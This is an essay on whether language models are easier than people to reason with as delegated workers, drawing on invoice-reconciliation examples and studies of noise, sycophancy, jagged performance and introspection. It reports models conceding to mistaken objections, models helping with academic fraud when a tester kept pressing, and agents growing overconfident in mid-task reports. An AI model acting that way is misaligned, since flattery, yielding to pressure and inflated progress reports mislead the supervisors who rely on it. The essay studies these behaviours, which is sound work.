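# Are language models easier to reason with than people, and what follows for delegating work to them?

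## What it means to reason with a worker, human or machine

To reason with someone is to ask why they did something, give them arguments, and expect the exchange to make some difference to what they do next. Supervisors have always done this with the people who work for them, and they now do it with language models, computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, draft documents and carry out office work. Whether a model is easier to reason with than a person affects how much work a supervisor can hand over and how closely she has to check it. Reasoning with a worker depends on several abilities, and a worker can have some without the others, as an ordinary bookkeeping task shows.

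Suppose a supervisor, the person who assigns a task, judges the result and answers for it, has forty supplier invoices to reconcile. This means checking each invoice against the purchase order, the record of goods received and the payments in the ledger, and setting aside any that do not match. The work is dull but easy to get wrong. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) lists some common difficulties: suppliers whose names appear in several forms, payments split across periods, and invoice dates that differ from payment dates. The paper's automated system allowed a difference of one cent in the amount and seven days in the date, and it matched eight invoices out of nine.

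A supervisor gives the same folder to a human analyst and a language model, and finds one error in each result. The analyst approved an invoice for 120 cartons although the warehouse had received only 100. The model reported an $1,800 invoice as unpaid, although the firm had paid $1,200 of it in March and $600 in April. When she asks why, the analyst says that this supplier often ships late and the other 20 cartons were probably on their way. The model replies that it found no payment of $1,800 in the ledger. Both answers sound sensible, but neither is strong evidence of what caused the error.

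### Four questions in one phrase

"Easier to reason with" could mean that the supervisor can predict what the worker will do, that she can trust the reasons it gives, that a sound argument changes its answer, or that a correction lasts.

After three years with the analyst, she might have predicted that he would be lenient with a familiar supplier. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) made mutual predictability one of the basic requirements of joint work, and argued that skilled teams acquire it through long experience together. People can often guess how a teammate is thinking by consulting their own thinking, but they warned that this does not usually work with automated agents. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe much the same problem with recent language models.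 They asked several models to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board and the movable pieces, but in most cases filled the board with invalid positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would at least have checked that the page did its job. Mineault and colleagues accept that newer models may get this task right, but argue that a person finds it hard to say in advance where the next such failure will be.

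A worker can reach the right answer and give a bad reason for it, so trusting the answer doesn't mean trusting the reason. Invoice tests now score the two separately. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), most of an invoice-screening program's score depends on whether it flags the right invoices, and a further 20% on whether its stated reason names the right discrepancy in enough detail for a reviewer to act on. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had models turn bundles of business documents into accounts and cite the documents behind each entry. For the model studied most closely, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, and firmer instructions about citing barely changed that figure. A wrong citation shows that the cited documents don't support the answer, but it leaves open what produced the answer, so it isn't quite the same as an insincere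 reason. Faithfulness is the extent to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. The supervisor has cause to wonder about it with both her workers, since the analyst may have thought of late shipments only when she asked.

Now suppose she objects. She tells the model that the $1,800 went out in two payments, and it corrects its report. Then she tells it, mistakenly, that another invoice is a duplicate, and it agrees with that as well. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user, right or wrong, sycophancy. A worker that yields to every objection is very easy to move and useless as a check. What she can learn from a concession depends on a ratio:

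P(worker concedes, if the objection is sound) ÷ P(worker concedes, if the objection is mistaken)

When a worker concedes, the odds that the objection was sound are multiplied by the rate at which the worker concedes to sound objections divided by the rate for mistaken ones. In an invented example, a model that concedes to 95 of every 100 sound objections and 90 of every 100 mistaken ones has a ratio of about 1.06, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the objection was sound. A stubborn analyst who concedes to 60 of every 100 sound objections and 10 of every 100 mistaken ones has a ratio of 6, so his agreement is much stronger evidence, though he is more tiresome to argue with.

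She will have another folder next month and would rather not explain split payments again. Correctability covers both how easily she can correct an error and how long the correction lasts. Even within a single job, models do not always handle new information well. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on twenty-four simulated tasks from daily life, office work and programming. In one version of each task, the model had the final information from the start. In another, it started with an outdated item and received an explicit correction when it first used that item. Both versions required the same final result. Of the 360 pairings of model and task, 52 succeeded when the model had the final information from the start but failed when it was corrected partway through, and 20 did the reverse. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers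 ran each version only once, but chance does not easily explain such an uneven split.

Correcting one kind of error can also worsen performance on another task. When Tumpati and colleagues showed models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. On smaller models, the same feedback cut the detection of contradictions between documents by 13 to 52 points. A supervisor who checked only the totals would have missed this decline.

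Some of the four abilities can be present while others are absent. An old spreadsheet macro does the same thing every time, anyone who can read its formula knows why, and a repair to the formula lasts until somebody changes it, but no argument can change what the macro does. The over-agreeable model is nearly the opposite, because argument moves it easily but the other three abilities are mostly missing.

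A worker who is easy to reason with may still be bad at the job or have bad aims. The analyst could be candid, open to argument and quick to learn, and still be hopeless at foreign currency. A bookkeeper who is stealing from the firm may be entirely predictable and accept corrections graciously, although he will eventually have to give a false reason for something, so aims and honest reasons are not wholly independent. Klein and colleagues list some shared commitment to common goals as a separate requirement for joint work, alongside being predictable and open to direction.

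Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, used "reason with" in an older, more demanding sense. He contrasted taking part in a human relationship with someone and seeing them as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". If your attitude to a person is wholly of the latter kind, he wrote, "you cannot reason with him", and can at most pretend to. On that view, a model might pass all four tests and still be something its supervisor merely operates. The tests can be applied without settling this, because they concern what the worker does. Still, a supervisor who rewords her instruction five times until she gets the right report is closer to handling the model than to reasoning with it, even if the exchange looks like a conversation.

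### How a language model answers, learns and remembers

A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude models is about three and a half English characters. At each step, the program uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs can produce different outputs. So if the supervisor runs the same folder through the same model twice, she may get two different reports. Unwanted variation of this sort is usually called noise, and it occurs in people's work too.

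In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. At that stage it follows instructions poorly. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further to change its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. People often rank alternative answers so that this training can push the model towards the kind they prefer.

An ordinary conversation does not change the weights. The supervisor's explanation of split payments goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Her instructions, the forty invoices and the model's earlier replies share that space. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills. This is partly because the model relates every token to every other, so ten times as much text means a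 hundred times as many pairs. When the window is nearly full, the software can have the model summarise everything and carry on from the summary, which may leave out a remark about split payments from the first hour.

Many models also write out their reasoning before or while they answer, which is called chain of thought. "It's as if they were talking to themselves," the researcher Andrea Gregor de Varda told MIT's McGovern Institute. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But it may not record everything that affected the answer.

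A model with tools can act as well as reply. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". On the invoice task, an agent would open the ledger, read the results, decide what to look up next and continue until it judged the job done. If it also had permission to post entries, its mistake about the $1,800 could lead to a second payment to the supplier.

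When the session ends, the model normally keeps nothing. *Long-running Agents*, an essay on the software engineer Addy Osmani's website, repeats Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. To make up for this, an agent can save notes in files outside the context window and read them when it next starts. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the customer decides where and how to store these files. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a further step, which the company calls dreaming. A scheduled process goes through past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the notes, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. So a model can carry the lesson about split payments into next month, but only as a written reminder that it has to find, read and apply each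 time.

### Why the comparison is hard

None of these accounting studies gave a human analyst the test it gave the models. In *FinBalance*, finance professionals only reviewed the records and the answer key. Much of the evidence on models and people likewise comes from separate studies of each, so readers have to compare the results themselves. Even a direct comparison can need different measures for people and models. De Varda's study gave both people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem to see how much effort each type took. It timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the difficulty of the problem.

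Performance also varies by model. In the uncorrected version of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, two of the fifteen models completed 22 of the 24 and three completed none, all with the same tools. Results also go out of date quickly. The best model in *FinBalance*, whose panel included GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. On DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2% across 101 accounting tasks. DualEntry is a vendor and its tasks are different, so the gap between the two benchmarks' scores does not measure progress, but it would be rash to judge today's models by the *FinBalance* panel. Supervisors' working habits can become outdated too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a workaround its engineers built because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs early as it neared its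 context limit, and warns that the assumptions behind such workarounds can go out of date as models improve.

It is no easier to generalize about people. A trainee and an accountant with twenty years' experience will make different errors and explain them differently, and even experts disagree about how well a document supports an entry. When pairs of finance professionals independently reviewed 25 of the *FinBalance* records, they always agreed on whether the cited documents were acceptable but chose the same grade only 72% of the time.

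Task length also matters. If a worker gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so 99% reliability per step gives only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. Under that rule, success falls from 80% to 50% when a task becomes roughly three times as long. Mineault and colleagues calculate that the same drop takes a fivefold increase in length for leading models since GPT-4, and a twenty-five-fold increase for people. They attribute the difference largely to people noticing that something has gone wrong and changing course. Some of it might instead come from pooling people of very different skill, since the more skilled people would keep the success rate up on long tasks. Either way, a comparison of people and models on five-minute problems is weak evidence of how they would compare on a week's work.

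A single exchange also can't replace months of working together. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test in which every model eventually helped with some requests to assist with academic fraud when the tester kept the conversation going with simple replies such as "can you tell me more". Supervisors learn what to expect from people by working with them for a long time. Klein and colleagues observed that bureaucracies with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. A supervisor whose model starts each day with no memory of earlier work is in a similar position.

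The result also depends on who is supervising. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, argue that the old principles of management carry over to agents surprisingly well: give a clear objective, specify the output, and set boundaries. But they concede that agents' mistakes can be bizarre. They also cite research from Harvard Medical School in which AI tools improved some doctors' diagnoses and worsened others', depending on how the doctor and the tool worked together. If the same is true of invoices, two supervisors could use the same model on the same folder and disagree about whether the model is easy to reason with.

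## Predicting what the worker will get right and wrong

A supervisor handing out a folder of invoices may wonder whether the worker would produce the same report if given the folder twice, and whether she can predict the worker's next error from the ones she has seen. Consistency makes errors easier to predict, but neither guarantees the other. A model that misreads every handwritten seven is consistent, but its next error will still surprise a supervisor who hasn't noticed the pattern. If an analyst gets careless late in the day, he may give two different answers about the same invoice, yet the supervisor may know exactly when to check his work.

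### The same case twice

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, separate several sources of unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Some workers are stricter than others overall, some are stricter about certain kinds of case, and a single worker's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. An organisation can measure much of this variation with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently and the organisation compares their answers. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so the method suits insurance premiums and prison sentences as well as invoices.

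Differences between people judging the same case are often far larger than managers expect. Executives at one insurance company guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by about 10% of their average premium. The typical difference was 55%. Kahneman and his co-authors also revisited a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges set sentences for 16 hypothetical crimes. The average sentence was seven years, and sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Differences in the judges' general severity had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The rest, also 2.4 years, came from judges being harsher or milder than their own norm in particular cases. (Standard deviations combine by their squares, so two parts of 2.4 make 3.4 rather than 4.8.) Each judge saw each case only once, so this second part mixes lasting quirks with the mood of the day. One person's judgments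 can also vary widely. Kahneman and other colleagues reported in a 2016 article that when software developers estimated the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

A firm that sends all its invoices to one model avoids differences between workers, but any blind spot the model has then affects every invoice. The model's answers can also still vary between runs and between wordings. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of variation on elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four questions, and within each family the questions differ only in surface details like names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and sixteen of them came out after the researchers finished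 writing the questions in July 2026.

The scoring punishes inconsistency heavily. For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be right. If a model got five runs right, only 5 of the 15 ways of picking four avoid the wrong one, so a single slip cuts the score for that question to a third. They then multiplied the scores of the four questions in a family, which gives the chance of sixteen right answers out of sixteen. Four of the models show the range:

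| Model | Right on a single run | Right on four runs of one question | Right on all sixteen runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies from run to run. Its chance of at least one right answer in four runs is 97.9%, barely above its chance of four right answers, so it gets the same questions wrong nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, has an 85.4% chance of at least one right answer and a 60.9% chance of four. Averaged over all eighteen models, roughly half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model missed on all six runs, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A supervisor who reran the task and compared the answers would therefore get no warning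 of many of the errors.

Most of the drop between the last two columns comes from requiring a model to get all four questions in a family right. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy on single questions is 93.8%, so if its failures within a family were unrelated, it would get all four right 77.4% of the time. The actual figure is slightly better, at 80.5%. The original questions and their variants were also about equally hard. Rewording a question doesn't seem to make a model worse on average, but it changes which questions the model gets wrong, so its errors are harder to predict.

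Kelly and colleagues also had four people answer the original question in each family once, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 136 questions in the final test, 90.8% of their answers were right, and all four people were right on 86 questions, or 63%. So four people will all get an easy question right less often than a strong model will get it right in all of four runs. The people and models answered the same questions, but the comparison isn't exact, because it sets variation between people beside variation within one model. The choice of questions also favoured the people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people had solved it and at least one earlier model had failed it.

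In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that researchers had earlier run with 31 US federal judges. Participants decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, whose four versions vary whether the defendant seems sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, who were less bound by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, like law students who had taken part in the same experiment. In a summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran describe trying to make the model decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

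In a second experiment, Posner and Saran asked 61 federal judges and GPT-5 which jurisdiction's law applied to an accident that hurt a passenger getting a lift from a friend, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. They varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law set a fixed rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, as Posner said in an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

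Anyone who knows the governing rule can therefore predict GPT-5's decision in such a case. Predicting a judge's decision also requires knowing something about the judge and the parties. But unlike repeated runs of one model, the 61 judges differ in outlook and experience, and the experiment doesn't show how often a single judge would reverse himself. Posner also doubts that consistency improves judging. Law students apply rules rigidly too, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Rigid rule-following mostly helps a supervisor whose invoices come with a written tolerance of one cent and seven days. It helps less if she relies on her analyst to notice when the rule gives a silly result.

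A model can also have low noise and still be quite biased. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. A worker with no personal tendency toward severity could achieve this merely by staying near the middle, and the average preserves any bias the judges share. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed less random variation than human jurors but the same psychological biases.

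### Guessing where the next error will fall

A worker's average score doesn't show where it makes errors. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%, and argues that the more predictable ones are better, all else being equal. One of the systems does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a passenger can look out of the window and decide whether to trust the car. Two others succeed and fail in combinations of bends and fog that fit no simple rule.

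People usually predict what a worker will get right by extrapolating from what they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tried to measure how people do this. They define a "human generalization function", which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given its answer to another. In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and literature.

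For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered did not change anyone's beliefs about the other. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy learns nothing about how well it does arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused the survey on pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and found that people generalize in fairly regular ways. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the replies. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that failures influence people's beliefs more than successes do.

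Extrapolation of this sort can make a stronger model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. Suppose a user has a hundred questions of each type. She sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The second model's success with multivariable calculus persuades her that it can do any mathematics, so she gives it all three hundred questions, and it gets the hundred on single-variable calculus wrong.

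To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored eight of them, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. A model scores higher when people's estimated confidence is high for answers that turn out right and low for answers that turn out wrong. Wrong answers can be given extra weight to represent users who rely on a model only when they are very sure of it. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for users who need just 50% confidence, but the worst (0.379) for users who need 99%, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca.

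This result is more modest than it sounds. With a 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model gets wrong, so the score mostly reflects how doubtful people would have been about those questions. Making fewer errors hardly helps GPT-4's score. Some of the effect also follows almost automatically from a model being accurate, because people who see more right answers come to expect them and are more surprised by the remaining errors. The gap between the two scores is only 0.013, and nobody in the study handed work to GPT-4.

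All eight models are now obsolete, but the worry behind the study still applies to the models of late 2026, because people's sense of what is difficult remains a poor guide to what a model finds difficult. Kelly and colleagues' human participants were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%), while the eighteen models were least accurate on images (83%) and most accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions (98%). Across nineteen narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote all the questions to trip up models, so the reversal may be weaker in ordinary work, but a supervisor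 still can't reliably predict a model's mistakes by asking herself what she would find hard.

Seeing a model handle a similar question doesn't help much either. Among the twelve best models, failing one question in a family of four was only weakly related to failing the other three. When one of these models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one. The failures weren't random, though, because different models tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant, although reviewers had checked that its logic matched the others and that its answer was unambiguous. One model's failure on a question may therefore help predict another's, even when a person would see nothing wrong with the question. Mineault and colleagues note that researchers have made good progress in building machine-learning systems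 that predict where other systems will succeed.

### What uneven performance costs

This kind of unevenness, often called jagged performance, is worse for users than they would expect from the average score. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses a simple economic model to show why.

Imagine all possible tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer drifts up and down at random as one moves along the line, so that answers to neighbouring tasks are similar and answers to distant ones may be very different. The AI knows the right answer only at certain scattered points. For a task in between, it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off its estimate. If the task lies a distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

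a × b ÷ (a + b)

The error is zero at the known points and largest midway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge and the gaps to its spans. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line will land in the AI's larger gaps more often than if every gap were equally likely. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

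Whether she should use the AI depends on how much error she can tolerate. Suppose each use is worth 1 − (squared error)/q, where a larger q means that errors matter less, and doing without the AI is worth 0. If q is 1, she breaks even on a span of 6 metres. A task is then worth 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on average on a short span and 1 − 8/6 = −0.33 on a long one. If she can't tell which span she is on, she can expect 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33 = −0.13 per task and should refuse the AI, although she would have thought it safe from the engineer's average of 5 metres. If she can see the spans, she can use the same AI only on the short ones, which gives her an average of 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13 per task.

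Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The span she is on now averages 3.4 metres, which makes using the AI blindly worthwhile. But she still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the errors are smaller but just as unevenly spread. In Gans's full version, the pylons are placed at random, and the span a user experiences is on average twice as long as the average span, however many pylons there are. Mineault and colleagues found a similar pattern in long software tasks. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. But a fivefold increase in task length still lowers their success rate from 80% to 50%.

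Gans offers a way to think about the problem but no evidence of how large it is. His arithmetic assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. If people mostly bring models common tasks, for which training data were plentiful, they will meet fewer long gaps than he supposes. The argument also applies to people, since a human analyst has gaps in his knowledge too. But his supervisor can often tell roughly where they are, because she knows what he trained in and notices when he hesitates. With a model, she has to learn where the gaps are or rely on some signal from the model, such as its stated confidence or an explanation.

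### Learning where a model fails

People can learn something about a particular model's weaknesses from a short lesson. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) recruited twenty people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. The participants decided whether they would use an AI model to answer each of twenty multiple-choice questions. They then studied written descriptions of the strengths and weaknesses of that model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and repeated the task with the same questions. Eighteen of the twenty became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large.

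An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found no benefit from such lessons, but it measured how often the person and the model together reached the right answer. Stringham and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, since someone may know that a model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it herself. Their own study had no comparison group that went through the questions twice without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the gain. Accuracy at predicting the model's failures also rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions.

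Such lessons depend on errors falling into groups that a person can recognize and remember. Stringham and colleagues looked for these groups in school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one requires. They counted a skill as worth teaching people about if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. As a model improves, its remaining errors may be too scattered for a short list of warnings to catch many of them.

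Models of late 2026 seem prone to misreading images. When Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause, it attributed 73% to misreading an image, most often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Reasoning for longer helps a great deal with symbols but little with images. When the researchers turned down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its family score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on images. A supervisor handling scanned invoices would do well to check what the model read from the scan before checking its sums. The errors can be hard to spot because many of the wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element.

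A smaller group of errors, about 8%, came from answering the familiar version of a question. Models gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though a crucial condition had been changed, or they accepted a false premise. A model might make the same mistake with an invoice from a regular supplier if one term had changed. Three of the four human participants also made this mistake, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

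### Asking the worker how it will do

The supervisor's job would be simpler if the worker could tell her in advance which tasks it was likely to get wrong. Its forecasts can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a worker always forecasts a 90% chance of success and succeeds 70% of the time. It is overconfident, but a supervisor who keeps records can correct for that by subtracting twenty points from each forecast. She still can't tell from the forecasts which tasks it will fail, because they are all the same. To be useful, forecasts have to be higher for the tasks the worker will complete than for the ones it will fail.

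In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher forecasts for the tasks they could do than for those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved from one to the next.

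In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row and let it see the results of its earlier jobs. A successful job earned a dollar and a failed one cost a dollar. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half and making money. It had become more cautious, but it was no better than before at telling which jobs it could complete. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start and earned about nothing. All the models made sensible decisions given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts stayed too high even after repeated failures.

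Working on a task doesn't reliably make a model better at predicting whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix problems in real software, a job that takes many steps, and asked for a new forecast after each step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because they slowly gained confidence even on tasks they would eventually fail. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. An agent's optimistic report midway through a long job may therefore be less useful to a supervisor than its estimate near the beginning.

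The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures are out of date. Kelly and colleagues provide a little evidence about newer models. When Anthropic's models got a question wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, against 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Hedging would be a helpful warning if the models did it less when they were right, but the researchers didn't check that.

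People are overconfident too, and the available evidence doesn't clearly show that they forecast their own success better than models do. Barkan and colleagues tested no people, but they cite two studies that compare people with models. Cash and colleagues gave both the same trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures to interpret, and found that the models' forecasts were typically at least as accurate as people's. Xu and colleagues compared models with published results on people, which is a less direct method, and found that the gap between confidence and performance changes less with task difficulty for models than for people. If that is right, a model's overconfidence may be easier to correct for, because the same amount can be subtracted for easy and hard tasks. Neither study included anything like the long programming jobs on which the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they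 worked.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated, but a few are quite good at judging how likely they are to be right. A supervisor can find out which kind of analyst she has by comparing his forecasts with his results over a few months. She can do the same with a model, although a new version may replace it before she has finished.

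## Whether people and models know why they decided

A supervisor who asks why a worker made a mistake usually wants to know what the worker will do next time. An analyst approved an invoice for 120 cartons when only 100 had arrived, and when his supervisor asked why, he said that this supplier often ships late. If that was his real reason, he will probably stay lenient with this supplier and be stricter with one he doesn't know. If he thought of it only when she asked, she learns very little from it about his next decision. Psychologists have argued about such after-the-fact reasons for half a century, and some recent work on language models borrows their methods.

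### Invented reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied it when the researchers suggested it.

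On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker might, rather than by looking inward. So the reasons they give will be right only when the true cause is easy to notice and is the sort of thing people expect to matter. Few people, for example, expect the position of stockings on a table to affect which pair they prefer, so they would not give it as a reason.

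*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment using a method called choice blindness. A participant looks at two photographs of faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then hands over the chosen photograph and asks for the reason, but on some trials uses sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants usually failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers found very few differences between the wording of these explanations and the wording of explanations for real choices. A supervisor therefore can't tell a real reason from an invented one by how sincere or detailed it sounds, though the result doesn't prove that people also invent their reasons for real choices.

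The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too strong. They said Nisbett and Wilson never defined which mental processes people supposedly can't report, stated their theory in a form no evidence could refute, and relied on several studies that used unsuitable statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed one of those studies, they found clear evidence that people knew what had influenced them. They thought it more useful to ask when people know their reasons than whether they ever do.

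The stocking experiment has a weakness of this kind, because the effect of position is visible only in the totals. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would still have picked the last pair, so some of those who denied its influence were probably right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are also wrong about what introspection should reveal in this case. A shopper might correctly report that she chose the pair that felt smoothest, without being able to tell that it felt smoothest because she came to it last. Likewise, the analyst could know that he trusted the supplier but be wrong about why he did.

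### Measuring how well people know their reasons

To check a stated reason, a researcher needs an independent measure of what drove the decision. One way to get it is to watch someone make many similar choices and infer from them which factors mattered.

Suppose a tenant is choosing between pairs of flats that differ in price, size and noise. Each flat gets a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each of the three. If she takes everything into account, a flat's value to her is

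(price weight × price score) + (size weight × size score) + (noise weight × noise score)

Flat A is cheap, small and quiet, with scores of 0.8 for price, 0.2 for size and 0.9 for noise. Flat B is expensive, large and rather noisy, with scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. If her weights are 0.2 for price, 0.7 for size and 0.1 for noise, A is worth 0.39 and B is worth 0.73, so she should choose B. A researcher who sees her choose B can't work out her weights from that one choice, because many other weights would lead to it. But after a hundred choices between varied pairs, far fewer sets of weights fit, and a computer can find the set that makes her choices most likely.

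The researcher then asks her how much each feature mattered, from 0 to 100. If she answers 50 for price, 80 for size and 30 for noise, the correlation between her answers and the fitted weights is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. If she mistakenly thinks price mattered most, and answers 80 for price and 50 for size, the correlation drops to 0.04.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this with nine features and a hundred choices per person. In two studies of homes to rent, the average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86. In a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, it was 0.57. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their average guess was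 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

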